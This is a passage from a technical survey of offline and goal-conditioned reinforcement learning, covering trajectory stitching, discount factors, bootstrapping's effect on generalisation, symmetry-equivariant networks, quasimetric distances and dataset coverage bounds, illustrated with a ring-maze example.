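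Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, question whether stitching needs bootstrapping. They point out that trajectories rarely meet in realistic tasks. An ant walking on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room almost never does. If no two trajectories share a state, a network can combine them only by treating different states as similar.

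They tested this with agents that carry boxes to targets on a grid. In one task, the training episodes only moved boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid, and the test required moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, Q-learning with a neural network (DQN) succeeded almost every time, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. With four boxes, DQN failed every time too. Many of its failures came from dropping one box in the final quarter too early, which created an arrangement that had never occurred in training.

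In the other task, one of three boxes was already on its target during training, and the test required moving all three. Most of the Monte Carlo methods did nearly as well on the test as in training. Enlarging the critic, the network that estimates values, improved both bootstrapping and Monte Carlo methods, and its size mattered more than the choice between them. Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping may be less necessary with large networks.

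This seems too strong. They compared critic sizes on the three-box task, where Monte Carlo methods already did fairly well, so the comparison doesn't show whether size could replace bootstrapping on the task with the quarters, where those methods had trouble with a single box. Their agents also collected 500 million transitions, whereas Ghugare and colleagues used fixed datasets. But the study shows that stitching can come from the network. If a network represents A and D similarly, it may give A some of D's value even when it learns from recorded returns alone. That helps if A and D really are alike. Ghugare and colleagues attribute the few successes of plain cloning in their tests to spurious regularities in the data.

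### The discount factor

Designers often choose the discount factor themselves rather than taking it from the task. Hessel and colleagues note that designers commonly discount rewards to make learning easier, even when they will judge the agent by its total undiscounted reward.

A discount factor γ gives an agent an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. The choice of γ can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 5 twenty steps later. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.61, so the agent should take the immediate reward. With γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth about 4.09, so the agent should wait.

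When each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, as in the ring maze, the shortest route is the best for any discount factor above zero. However, the differences in return between routes can be too small to learn. A route of n steps has a return of −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), so one additional step lowers the return by γⁿ. In a larger maze with the goal 50 steps away, this reduction is about 0.005 with γ = 0.9 and 0.61 with γ = 0.99.

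With few data, however, a lower discount factor can act as a regulariser by limiting the influence of chance patterns in the data. Suppose a learner overestimates the reward of every step by 0.1. In a long episode, its value estimates will be too high by 0.1 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + …, which comes to 1 with γ = 0.9 and to 10 with γ = 0.99. Random errors partly cancel, unlike these, but a lower γ also gives less weight to distant consequences, which are usually the hardest to estimate from a small dataset.

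Wibault and colleagues quote an error bound for offline learning that shows the same dependence. With everything else in the bound held fixed, the error in the expected return is proportional to

1/√((1 − γ)³ N)

where N is the size of the dataset. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore means that we need 1,000 times as much data to guarantee the same error. Much of this is a matter of scale, because the largest possible return also grows tenfold. If we measure the error relative to that maximum, we need ten times as much data. Lowering γ doesn't give us the better guarantee for free, since the bound then concerns a different objective.

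A toy experiment by Hessel and colleagues separates the discount factor's effect on ease of learning from its effect on the objective. Their agent starts in the middle of a chain of nine states. A step left gives a reward of −1, a step right gives a small positive reward that increases along the chain, and reaching the right end gives 9 more. Moving right is best whatever the discount factor, but after 5,000 steps the agents with discount factors between 0.5 and 0.9 did better than those with lower or higher values. These differences must come from how easily the agents learned.

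### Replacing hand-made components

Hessel and colleagues also tested how much Atari agents depend on components that designers choose by hand. They built an agent with four adaptive components, and then replaced one of these at a time with the usual fixed version. They ran each agent on 57 games:

| Fixed component | Adaptive replacement | Better on Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat each action four times | Agent chooses how often to repeat, up to six times | Fixed, by a little |
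| Tuned discount factor | Agent adjusts the discount factor as it learns | Adaptive, by a little |
| Clip rewards to between −1 and 1 | Rescale returns by their running mean and spread | Fixed, clearly |
| Small greyscale frames, four at a time | Full-size colour frames and a recurrent network | Adaptive |

The agent adjusts its discount factor, γ, by making an update with the current value and then using new experience to calculate whether a slightly different γ would have led to a better undiscounted return. The learned factors varied widely between games, with the effective horizon growing to nearly 1,000 steps or more in some and shrinking in others.

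Clipping was the only component whose removal clearly hurt performance. Rescaling also keeps updates to a manageable size, so clipping must help in some other way. Hessel and colleagues suggest that collecting rewards often, regardless of their size, is a good strategy in many Atari games. In a few games, such as Centipede, the agent with clipping got stuck and the one with rescaling did much better.

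Agents did very poorly if they lacked both the fixed and the adaptive version of either discounting or the treatment of reward size. They needed some assumption about each, but a designer didn't have to fix its exact form in advance.

The adaptive components showed more of an advantage on new tasks. Hessel and colleagues tested the fully adaptive agent and the one with all the fixed components on 28 simulated control tasks, without retuning either. The adaptive agent did much better on average, and overall it even beat an earlier agent tuned for those tasks. The two agents differed in all four components, so we can't tell which made the difference. Distortion from clipping can't be the reason, because rewards in these tasks already lie between 0 and 1.

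### What bootstrapping does to a network

Bootstrapping lets an algorithm combine trajectories, but several studies between 2020 and 2022 found that it also makes neural networks generalise worse from one state to another.

When a network learns from one state, the change in its weights also changes its predictions for other states, an effect called interference. Interference can do harm, but the network could not generalise without it. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measure it as the inner product of the gradients of the error on two examples. If this is positive, a small update that reduces the error on one example also reduces the error on the other.

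They give an example of how bootstrapping can spoil this effect. In a run of states without rewards or discounting, the target for each state is the estimate for the next one. If the estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, each is 1 below its target, and an update that raises all of them brings every estimate closer to its current target. If they are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, each is also off by 1, but they are alternately too low and too high, so the same update makes half of them worse.

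Bengio and colleagues measured how learning from one moment of an Atari game affected errors at moments up to 30 steps earlier or later. When a network learned fixed targets from an already trained agent, errors at nearby moments fell too. With Q-learning, this benefit was less than a tenth as large and faded faster as the moments got further apart. It was smaller still when the network learned from a fixed dataset of expert play rather than by playing the game itself, so offline learning does not avoid the problem. Targets that relied less on bootstrapping and more on recorded returns made the gradients at neighbouring moments more alike.

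The evidence linking low interference to poor generalisation is weaker. In a task where agents classified a picture by moving a small window over it, agents with lower interference tended to do worse on new pictures, whereas ordinary classifiers with lower interference tended to do better. But the correlation was weak when Bengio and colleagues pooled results from networks and training sets of different sizes. Ordinary regression also showed a weak correlation in the same direction as the agents, so bootstrapping may not be the only cause.

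Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mathematical explanation, which we can follow with just two states that always lead to each other. Any error in their values is a mixture of two patterns: a shared error, where both estimates are off by the same amount in the same direction, and an opposite error, where one is too high and the other too low by the same amount. Moving one step through the environment multiplies the shared pattern by λ = 1 and the opposite pattern by λ = −1. With small updates, bootstrapping shrinks each error over training time t by the factor

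e^(−(1 − γλ)t)

With γ = 0.9, the exponent is −0.1t for the shared error and −1.9t for the opposite error. At t = 1, about 90% of the shared error remains but only 15% of the opposite error. Monte Carlo learning would leave 37% of each. The shared error shrinks slowly because the targets have almost the same error as the estimates, so the difference between them is small.

In larger environments, bootstrapping likewise corrects abrupt differences between successive states first and the broad pattern of values last. Supervised training of a network usually fits the broad pattern first. Lyle and colleagues argue that fitting irregular targets early leads the network to treat states separately. On Atari games with frequent rewards, they found that updates to value networks came to resemble updates to a lookup table, in which changing one entry doesn't affect the others. These networks generalised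 less between states after training than they had with random weights.

If the early targets harm generalisation, a new network trained only on the finished policy should generalise better. Lyle and colleagues tested this with agents trained on ten levels of each Procgen game. The new networks' shortfall on unseen levels was equal to or smaller than the original agents', and their scores on those levels were significantly higher in several games. Weak generalisation can therefore result partly from how the original network was trained, rather than from what its policy contains.

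Another possible cause is that the training data change as the policy improves. Igl (2020) examines this in *Inductive Biases and Generalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) found that such temporary changes can permanently affect a network's internal representation and harm generalisation. Repeatedly transferring the current policy to a new network during training improved their results on the generalisation benchmarks Procgen and Multiroom. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, describes a related problem, capacity loss, in which a network becomes less able to fit new targets as training goes on.

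Copying a policy into a new network removes both the early bootstrapped targets and some of the changes in the data, so we can't use it to work out how much each contributes. Offline learning partly separates them, since the dataset stays fixed while the bootstrapped targets still change.

In the box-carrying task, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found that larger critics generalised better, with or without bootstrapping. Bengio and colleagues had earlier found that larger networks showed less interference under temporal-difference learning, which suggests that they would generalise worse. Bortkiewicz and colleagues did not measure interference, and their larger critics also had a newer design with residual connections, so both findings may be correct for the networks studied. But the earlier result is no longer a good reason to expect that enlarging a value network will make it memorise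 more.

### How much is borrowed

Bellman targets and discounting come from the study of sequential decisions, and they affect what an agent can learn from a dataset, so Foerster's claim doesn't hold for objectives. Outcome-conditional cloning is the clearest case of a method that takes both its objective and its network from supervised learning. It generally cannot stitch trajectories together unless someone changes the data or adds a value estimate.

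For networks, the claim is mostly right, since the standard ones assume little about actions or goals. Borrowing these networks and their optimisers also causes problems, because they were developed for fixed targets and bootstrapping makes the targets move. The method of Wibault and colleagues fits this narrower version of the claim. It trains its value functions and policies with existing reinforcement learning losses, but introduces a new way for the agent to represent states, goals and options.

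Networks whose value estimates must obey the triangle inequality, as distances do, are one exception. They build in the fact about decision problems that going from A to C through B can't be shorter than the shortest route from A to C. Such a network did worse than a plain one in Bortkiewicz and colleagues' box-carrying task. The researchers suspect that its ability to represent routes that are longer in one direction than the other was an unnecessary complication, because every route on their grid is as long as its reverse.

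## Symmetry, distance and planning in decision problems

A network that obeys the triangle inequality, like the one that did poorly at carrying boxes, builds in a fact about routes, much as convolution builds in a fact about images. An agent could also benefit from a network that treats routes in one part of the world as mirror images of routes in another, or treats a long route as a chain of shorter ones. Both ideas have exact definitions, and we can describe in advance where each will fail.

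### Merging states and actions

In the same ring maze of eight cells, the agent now starts in b1, in the middle of the bottom row, and the goal is in b3, in the middle of the top row. This makes the left and right halves of the maze mirror images. If we swap column a with column c and east with west, every possible step becomes another possible step with the same reward. For example, moving east from a3 reaches the goal, and so does moving west from c3.

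An MDP homomorphism uses such facts to replace a decision process with a smaller one. It consists of a map σ from states to abstract states and, for each state s, a map αₛ from actions to abstract actions. Two conditions must hold for all states and actions:

R̄(σ(s), αₛ(a)) = R(s, a)

T̄(σ(s′) | σ(s), αₛ(a)) = Σ T(s″ | s, a), summed over all s″ with σ(s″) = σ(s′)

Here R and T are the rewards and transition probabilities of the original process, and R̄ and T̄ are those of the smaller one. Two state-action pairs can therefore merge only if they earn the same reward and lead to each group of merged states with the same probability.

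In the mirrored maze, the eight cells become five abstract states: b1, the pair a1 and c1, the pair a2 and c2, the pair a3 and c3, and the goal. East in column a and west in column c become one abstract action, "inwards". In b1, east and west merge into "sideways". This reduces the number of state-action pairs from 28 to 15, excluding the goal, where the episode ends. Merging states without renaming actions would not work, because the agent needs to move in opposite directions from a3 and c3.

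We can now solve the smaller maze and translate its policy back to the original maze, a step called lifting. "Inwards" becomes east in a3 and west in c3, and "sideways" in b1 becomes east or west with equal probability. Ravindran and Barto showed in 2001 that lifting an optimal policy gives an optimal policy for the original process.

### Policies with a built-in mirror

Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, built such symmetries into neural networks. Their policies are equivariant, so reflecting the state swaps the probabilities of the corresponding actions. To construct a suitable layer, they take any matrix of weights W and average it over the group G of transformations, which includes leaving everything as it is:

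S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ K_g⁻¹ W L_g

The matrix L_g transforms the input and K_g transforms the output. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the input is four numbers: the cart's position, the pole's angle and the velocity of each. A reflection changes the sign of all four and swaps the actions "push left" and "push right". Suppose a single layer has four weights w₁ for pushing left and four weights w₂ for pushing right. The average replaces them with (w₁ − w₂)/2 and (w₂ − w₁)/2, so only four of the eight weights remain free. What the network learns about a pole falling to the left then also applies, with the actions swapped, to a pole falling to the right.

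The designer supplies this link between states and actions, which ordinary convolution and attention lack, by choosing K_g.

The equivariant networks learned faster than standard ones on CartPole, on the video game Pong, and on a small grid world with 90-degree rotational symmetry, where the agent chases prey. On Pong they also learned faster than networks trained on reflected copies of the data, so augmentation is not a full substitute for building the symmetry in. The advantage was much smaller on Breakout, another Atari game. The method also requires someone to identify the symmetry. Van der Pol and colleagues note that computing symmetries exactly is as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure, even with full knowledge of the transitions.

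### Turning the goal as well

When the goal is fixed at b3, the left-right mirror is the only symmetry of the ring maze that we can use, because the others would move the goal. A goal-conditioned policy can use all of them, because we can transform the goal together with the state. The walls look the same after four rotations (counting the one that changes nothing) and four reflections. Under these eight transformations, the 64 pairs of state and goal fall into 10 classes, and solving one pair in a class gives us the solutions for the rest.

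Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, state the general rule. If rewards and transitions stay the same when a transformation h acts on state, action and goal g together, then

Q*(hs, ha, hg) = Q*(s, a, g) and π*(hs, hg) = hπ*(s, g)

where the asterisk marks the optimal values and policy. They applied this to simulated robot arms, whose tasks mostly look the same after a rotation about the vertical axis, and used eight evenly spaced rotations.

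The agents use contrastive learning. One network encodes the state and action, another encodes the goal, and training makes the two codes similar when the goal came later in the same trajectory. To keep the similarity unchanged when both inputs are rotated, each code consists of blocks with one number for each rotation, and rotating the input shifts the numbers round the block. With four rotations, blocks of (1, 2, 0, 3) and (2, 0, 1, 1) have an inner product of 2 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 5. Rotating both inputs gives (3, 1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 0, 1), and the inner product is 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 5 again. A simpler design, which pools each block into one number, for example by averaging, did far worse. Rotating the goal alone doesn't change its pooled code, so the agent cannot tell a goal to the north from one to the east.

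Tangri and colleagues also trained agents offline, on small sets of trajectories from imperfect policies. The success rates were:

| Task | Trajectories | Equivariant | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point (Fetch) | 5 | 90% | 57% |
| Reach a point (Fetch) | 10 | 97% | 90% |
| Push a block (Fetch) | 10 | 36% | 28% |
| Push a block (Fetch) | 50 | 47% | 41% |
| Push an object (Sawyer) | 10 | 60% | 45% |
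| Push an object (Sawyer) | 50 | 73% | 68% |

Building in symmetry under eight rotations helped less than eight times the data would have. In the reaching task, the equivariant agent with 5 trajectories only matched the plain agent with 10. In both pushing tasks, the equivariant agent with 10 trajectories did worse than the plain agent with 50, so the symmetry helped less than a fivefold increase in data. In an online task where the goal's position hardly varied, a plain agent did best, which makes sense because rotated goals never came up.

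### Symmetries that agents learn unaided

Agents may also learn symmetries that nobody built in. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two agents with almost identical networks on a labyrinth where reaching the goal takes six choices between two branches. Both agents solved the labyrinth, one by learning values with DQN and the other by using PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and learns values only to make those adjustments less noisy.

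The researchers then compared the networks' internal activations for every pair of cells. DQN's activations were similar for cells that a homomorphism merges, while PPO's were similar for cells with the same best action. These groupings overlap little. The homomorphism merges 2.4% of all pairs and 30% share a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are merged.

DQN learns from stored past experience and PPO from fresh experience, so the difference between them could have come from the data. To check, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with SARSA, which learns values like DQN but from fresh experience like PPO. Its activations resembled DQN's, which suggests that the objective caused the difference. The researchers concede that the merged cells in this labyrinth are also the ones with matching values, so DQN may have learned to group cells by value rather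 than by the structure of the maze. In Pong, where they could only compare screens with their mirror images, DQN's preference for mirrored pairs was slight.

Halvagal and colleagues also tested whether these groupings help an agent learn a new task. Each agent trained on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, received new output layers, and then trained on another. DQN scored higher than it did when trained from scratch in five of the six combinations, and PPO did so in one. But one of DQN's gains was only 0.01 points, and most of the others were smaller than the reported standard deviations. In the sixth combination, from Space Invaders to Pong, DQN's score fell from 11.8 to 5.9. They point out that the mirror line is vertical in Space Invaders and horizontal in Pong. This difference cannot fully explain the drop, because the line also changes direction between Breakout and Pong,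 where DQN gained 0.9 points. They describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation that still needs a causal test.

The last experiment used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which received a small labyrinth as text and had to find its way to a fixed goal. In all six text formats, its activations were similar for positions with the same best move. They also reflected the homomorphism when the labyrinth appeared as a tree diagram and, to a lesser extent, as a list of connections in order from the root, but not when the same connections appeared in random order. The text format determined which symmetry appeared in the model's activations, much as the objective did for DQN and PPO.

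### A wall on one side

We can break the symmetry of the mirrored maze by putting a wall between c3 and the goal at b3, so the agent can enter the goal only from a3. A mirrored policy that goes east from a3 must still go west from c3, where it now pushes against the wall forever. It must also go east and west from b1 equally often, so it fails half the time.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, argue that real environments are almost never fully symmetric. To analyse the damage, they average the rewards and transitions over the symmetry. In our maze, moving inwards from a3 or c3 then succeeds with a probability of one half. With γ = 0.9, the best values are as follows:

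| Cell | True maze with the wall | Averaged maze |
|---|---|---|
| a3 | −1.00 | −1.82 |
| a2 | −1.90 | −2.64 |
| a1 | −2.71 | −3.37 |
| b1 | −3.44 | −4.04 |
| c1 | −4.10 | −3.37 |
| c2 | −4.69 | −2.64 |
| c3 | −5.22 | −1.82 |

The averaging changes the outcome of just two moves, but the values of all seven cells are wrong, because each Bellman update passes the error on. Chang and colleagues prove that if averaging changes any single update by at most δ, no Q-value can be wrong by more than δ/(1 − γ). For our maze, their formula gives δ = 2 × 0.9 × 10 × 0.5 = 9, and therefore a limit of 90. The largest actual error is about 3.9, and all values lie between −10 and 0, so the limit is no use as an estimate. But the result correctly implies that a local fault can affect distant states, and that the possible error grows with the horizon.

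Chang and colleagues detect where the symmetry fails and use an unconstrained network there. They train one equivariant and one unconstrained model to predict the next state. The equivariant model has to make mirrored predictions for moving inwards from a3 and from c3, so it must be wrong about at least one of them, while the unconstrained model can get both right. Where the two models disagree more than usual, a learned switch selects unconstrained value and policy networks. Chang and colleagues report that their agents significantly outperformed both strictly and more loosely equivariant ones on grid, walking and manipulation tasks.

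The remedy can still produce wrong values, as in our maze. Moving north from a2 and moving north from c2 are mirror images over the next step, so the switch uses the equivariant value network for both, and that network must give them the same value. But their true values are −1.90 and −5.70, because of a wall further on. Detecting the wall also depends on the data. If no recorded trajectory tried to go west from c3, the unconstrained model has no basis for predicting that the move will fail.

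### Shortest routes and the triangle inequality

Distance is a bias of a different kind, which doesn't require any two parts of the environment to look alike. A quasimetric is a function d of two states that satisfies three conditions:

- d(s, s) = 0
- d(s, g) > 0 if s and g are different
- d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g) for every state w

The last condition is the triangle inequality, which the lengths of shortest routes satisfy because a route through w can't be shorter than the shortest route. An ordinary metric must also give the same distance in both directions, but shortest routes can be longer one way than the other. If the passage between a1 and b1 in the ring maze were a door that opens only from a1, the agent would need one step to get from a1 to b1 and seven to get back.

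When every step earns −1 and we don't discount, the optimal value of reaching goal g from state s is −d(s, g), where d is the distance from s to g. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) proves that the negative of any optimal goal-reaching value function is a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric corresponds to the optimal values of some decision process. A network that can represent all quasimetrics and nothing else therefore excludes only functions that could not be the negative of an optimal value function. This holds only if the goal can vary, since the values for a single goal may form almost any pattern.

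The values of a poor policy may violate the triangle inequality. For example, a policy might take one step from a1 to a2 and one step from a2 to a3, but go the other way round the ring when it starts in a1 and its goal is a3. That trip takes six steps, which is more than 1 + 1. A quasimetric network cannot represent these travel times, so it is biased towards the values of good policies, even when the data come from bad ones.

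The triangle inequality also allows a kind of stitching, even without bootstrapping. In the earlier example with trajectories A–B–C and D–B–E, a network that has learned that A is one step from B and B is one step from E cannot output a distance greater than 2 from A to E.

*NFTR* (2026) uses the triangle inequality only to weight recorded actions in a form of imitation learning. The quantity d(s, w) + d(w, g) − d(s, g) indicates how much of a detour it is to go from s to g through w. In a quasimetric network, this quantity can't be negative, even before training, and the method doesn't require accurate distances.

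### Planning invariance and the doubling argument

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use distances of this kind to explain how an agent trained on nearby goals could reach distant ones. They call this horizon generalisation. A policy with this property is optimal for every goal if it is optimal for all goals closer than some threshold c.

Their argument relies on a second property, planning invariance. Suppose a planner picks a waypoint w on a shortest route from s to g. A policy is invariant under that planner if it takes the same action whether its goal is g or w:

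π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

For such a policy, breaking a journey into stages brings no advantage. Myers and colleagues prove that for every planner that picks waypoints on shortest routes, some policy that always takes the action with the smallest remaining distance is invariant. ("Some" is necessary because two routes can be equally short, and the policy then has to choose the same one as the planner.)

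Now suppose the policy takes a shortest route from every state whenever the goal is less than 5 steps away. If the goal is 8 steps away, the planner can choose a waypoint halfway along a shortest route. The waypoint is 4 steps away, so the policy's next action towards it also begins a shortest route to the goal. By planning invariance, the policy takes the same action when we give it the goal directly. The goal is then 7 steps away, and we can repeat the argument until it is less than 5 steps away, where the original assumption applies. The policy is therefore optimal for all goals less than 10 steps away. The same reasoning extends this radius to 20, then 40, and so on. After n doublings, a starting radius of c becomes 2ⁿc.

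The triangle inequality alone does not guarantee this. A table of distances for the ring maze can satisfy the inequality and be right everywhere except from a1 to c3, where it gives 2.5 instead of 4. An agent in a1 heading for c3 that adds one step to the remaining distance gets 1 + 3 = 4 for going north or east, but 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 for walking into a wall and staying where it is. It will therefore stay in a1 forever, although it takes a shortest route to every goal less than 4 steps away. Myers and colleagues avoid the problem by defining their policy with the distance that the best possible policy would achieve. Their theorem therefore doesn't establish that training will find such a distance, and we need experiments to test whether it does.

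### How far trained agents got

Myers and colleagues first experimented in a maze small enough to store every distance in a table. They collected 3,000 random walks of 50 steps, which connected only 14% of all start and goal pairs. A policy based on the average recorded travel times did worse the further away the goal was. The researchers then replaced each distance d(s, g) with the smallest sum d(s, w) + d(w, g) over intermediate states w, and repeated this until nothing changed. With the corrected distances, the policy generalised almost perfectly to distant goals. They acknowledge that this is hardly surprising, since the procedure closely resembles Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

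In the same maze, they trained neural networks with contrastive learning and measured η, the fraction of the success rate that remained when the distance to the goal doubled. It was about 0.8 for a quasimetric network and about 0.5 for networks that measure the straight-line distance between two learned codes. A plain dense network trained with the same loss as the quasimetric one did worse than either. If η stays constant, an agent that always succeeds at distance 5 would have a success rate at distance 160, five doublings later, of 0.8⁵ or 33% with the quasimetric network and 0.5⁵ or 3% with the straight-line networks.

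Myers and colleagues treat η = 0.5 as a critical value because above it the success rates summed over all distances become infinite. The sum can be infinite even when success at any particular long distance is rare, so an agent with η slightly above 0.5 may still be of little use for long journeys.

Networks that gained less from extra waypoints also tended to have a higher η, as the theory predicts. The exception was a random policy, which was perfectly planning-invariant because its actions did not depend on the goal. It often missed even the nearest goals, so it had no reliable success to extend to more distant ones.

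Another test used a simulated four-legged robot with 27 observed variables and 8 controlled joints. The robot trained on goals up to 10 metres away and then had to reach more distant ones. Both the learning algorithm and the architecture affected how well it did, but no method generalised perfectly. The quasimetric network kept more of its success than the standard contrastive network when distances doubled, both for the same robot in a winding maze and for a simulated humanoid. These tests covered distances up to 50 metres.

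These results seem to contradict the box-carrying experiments of Bortkiewicz and colleagues, who suspected that the ability to represent one-way distances had hurt their quasimetric network's performance. That can't be the whole explanation, because the quasimetric network did best in the small maze of Myers and colleagues, where moves are also reversible. The coverage of the training data may matter more. The random walks passed through the maze that the agents later had to cross, whereas carrying several boxes can lead to arrangements that never occurred in training.

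### Where short-range data are missing

The doubling argument starts from a policy that reaches every nearby goal from every state. Myers and colleagues stress that this base case must hold everywhere, and that in practice it is an assumption about what the training data cover.

In a corridor of 100 cells, the data might contain many short walks within cells 1 to 45 and within cells 56 to 100, but none in between. The triangle inequality connects cell 1 with cell 45, and cell 56 with cell 100, even if no single walk went that far. It cannot connect cell 40 with cell 60, because no chain of known short distances crosses the gap. A network will still output a distance between them, but that number depends on its other biases. The theorem thus covers unseen pairs of start and goal, such as the 86% in the maze experiment, but not unseen states.

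Myers and colleagues allow one exception, that assumptions about symmetry might extend the argument to states missing from the data. For example, suppose the dataset for the ring maze has walks through every cell except c2, and the goal is c3. From the recorded steps alone, the shortest known route from c1 to c3 is six steps long, through b1 and up the left side. If the network also has the left-right mirror built in, it can infer from the steps between a1, a2 and a3 that c1 is one step from c2 and c2 is one step from c3. By the triangle inequality, the distance from c1 to c3 is then at most 2 steps.

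The same combination can spread a mistake. Myers and colleagues mention that when a quasimetric network estimates one distance by analogy, the estimate can change its other distances too. If there is an unrecorded wall between c2 and c3, the network will still estimate that c3 is two steps from c1, and therefore at most three steps from b1. An agent in b1 will head east and get stuck at the wall in c2, although it could have reached c3 in five steps by going west.

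## Coverage: when a dataset supports a policy

The missing stretch of corridor and the unrecorded cell c2 are both gaps in coverage, which is how fully a dataset includes the states a given policy would visit and the actions it would take there. The same dataset can cover one policy and not another. In the ring maze with its start in a1 and its goal in c3, recorded walks through a3 cover a policy that goes north from a1 but not one that goes east.

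### Four gaps in a dataset

A dataset can lack a state altogether. If no recorded walk enters c2, the learner has no evidence that going north from there leads to the goal.

A dataset can also contain a state but lack one of its actions, as when all ten recorded visits to b3 went west. This gap affects training directly, because a Q-learning target takes the maximum over all actions in the next state. To update the value of the step from a3 to b3, the learner needs an estimate of Q(b3, east), which no recorded step has corrected. An unvisited cell such as c2 enters a target only if some recorded step ends there.

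Sometimes the data contain the good action, but too rarely for a policy to learn it reliably. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of leaving the agent where it was. If the agent tried to go east on only two of 1,000 visits to b3, there is a 4% chance that it slipped both times, and the data would then look as if there were a wall. Even on a dry floor, a policy cloned from these visits would go east only 0.2% of the time. A low-quality region is a part of the state space where the dataset has transitions, but few or none with good actions.

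Finally, a state and a goal may never occur together, and how much harm this does depends on the algorithm. Suppose the dataset contains every two-step walk in the maze and nothing longer. From each cell, these walks reach five of the eight cells, including the starting cell. So 40 of the 64 pairs of state and goal occur in the same walk, and 24 pairs, such as a1 and c3, do not. The dataset still contains every transition, and the goal does not affect where a move leads. Q-learning can therefore attach the goal c3 to any recorded step and stitch together the four-step route, which outcome-conditional cloning cannot do.

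### Measuring coverage

To compare a policy with a dataset, we need to know how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The occupancy measure gives this as a share, with later visits counting for less:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. With γ = 0.9, the route through a3 gives occupancies of 0.1 for north from a1, 0.09 for north from a2, 0.081 for east from a3 and 0.0729 for east from b3. The remaining 0.656 is the goal's occupancy, if we treat the agent as staying there after the episode ends.

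The concentrability coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of a policy's occupancy of the pair to the pair's share of the dataset. If the best policy makes 2% of its visits to a pair that makes up 0.02% of the dataset, the ratio for that pair is 100. A dataset of 100,000 transitions would then contain the pair about 20 times, compared with about 2,000 times if the data followed the policy's occupancy.

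One poorly covered pair of state and action is enough to make the coefficient large. If going east from b3 makes up 0.1% of the maze dataset, the coefficient is at least 0.0729/0.001, or about 73, however good the rest of the data are. If the step never occurs, the coefficient is infinite, whether the agent never visited b3 or visited it but never went east. A missing pair of state and goal affects the coefficient only if we count the goal as part of the state. The coefficient is then infinite until the learner relabels the recorded steps with other goals.

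### How coverage enters an error bound

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, survey the theory of learning from fixed datasets. One of their basic results limits the error in estimating a policy's value from n independent transitions. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most of the order of

1/(1 − γ)² × √( C log(|F|/δ) / n )

Here |F| is the number of candidate value functions, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

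The proof uses the Bellman error, which is the difference between a value estimate and the expected reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state. With enough data, the learner can find a function whose squared Bellman error is small on average over the dataset. But the error in the policy's value equals the average Bellman error over the policy's own occupancy, divided by 1 − γ, so the proof has to bound this average in terms of the one over the dataset.

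C converts the average error over the dataset into a bound on the average error over the policy's visits. Suppose the squared Bellman error averages 0.0001 over the dataset. In the worst case, all of it falls on the pair that makes up 0.02% of the data, so the squared error there is 0.5. A policy that makes 2% of its visits to this pair has an average squared error of 0.01, which is 100 times the average over the dataset.

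Since C and n enter the bound only through C/n, a coefficient of 100 has the same effect as losing 99% of the data. Lengthening the horizon by raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 100, or by 10 relative to the largest possible return, so we need 100 times as much data for the same relative guarantee. With the bound that Wibault and colleagues quote, ten times as much is enough, so the exact dependence on the horizon varies between results.

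A bound in terms of C is already a great improvement on one that treats whole trajectories as the unit of data. Jiang and Xie give the example of a single state with two actions, where the recorded agent chose at random. A policy that always takes the first action is twice as likely as the recorded agent to take it at each step, so over 20 steps it is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely to produce that sequence of actions. A method that reweights whole trajectories can need a corresponding amount of data. The concentrability coefficient is only 2, because all the sequences pass through the same state.

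The coefficient can still exaggerate the problem for a learner that generalises. Jiang and Xie describe finer measures that consider only the Bellman errors that the learner's functions can have. Suppose these errors are always linear in x, the number of steps to the goal, and the dataset contains equally many states with x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A state with x = 20 never occurs, so a policy that visits it has an infinite coefficient. But a linear error that is small on the data cannot be arbitrarily large at 20. Its square there is at most 1 + (20 − 3)²/2 = 145.5 times the average over the dataset, where 3 is the mean of the recorded distances and 2 their variance. An inductive bias can thus stand in for missing data, at a considerable cost in precision and only if the assumption is true. (Merging states changes the coefficient as well.)

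### Covering one policy or all of them

An algorithm that looks for the best policy compares many candidates, and an overestimate of any of them can mislead it. François-Lavet and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid. An agent that always goes left collects 0.6 every three steps, or 0.2 per step. On the right it collects 1 every six steps on average, or about 0.17 per step. With the limited data in their example, there is about a 58% chance that at least one transition on the right makes the reward of 1 look certain. A learner that treats the recorded frequencies as the true probabilities may then go right and earn a sixth less than it could.

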